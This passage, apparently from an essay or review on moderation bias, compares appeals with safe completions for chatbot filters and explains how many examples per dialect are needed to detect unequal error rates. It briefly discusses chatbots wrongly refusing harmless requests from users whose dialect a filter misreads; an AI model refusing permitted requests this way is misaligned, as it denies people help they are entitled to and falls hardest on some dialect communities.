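Appeals can correct a wrongly deleted post or suspended account if the reviewers know the user's dialect. They are much less useful for chatbots, because few people will wait for a reviewer to approve a request for a joke. Appeals also don't help people who give up or never learn that a filter was involved. Safe completions, which give a limited answer instead of refusing, are more practical for chatbots because they harm a wrongly suspected user less than a refusal does.

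Developers need both error rates for each group to judge any of these remedies, but many evaluations don't report them. Hu gives no breakdown by group or dialect, and Silva found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

Such comparisons also need enough examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* calculates that if a filter had the same 10% error rate for ten dialects, a test with 100 examples of each would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results by chance. About 200 examples per dialect are usually enough to detect a dialect with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, and about 800 are enough for a 5-point difference. A developer needs that many harmless examples per dialect to compare false alarms, and as many harmful ones to compare misses.
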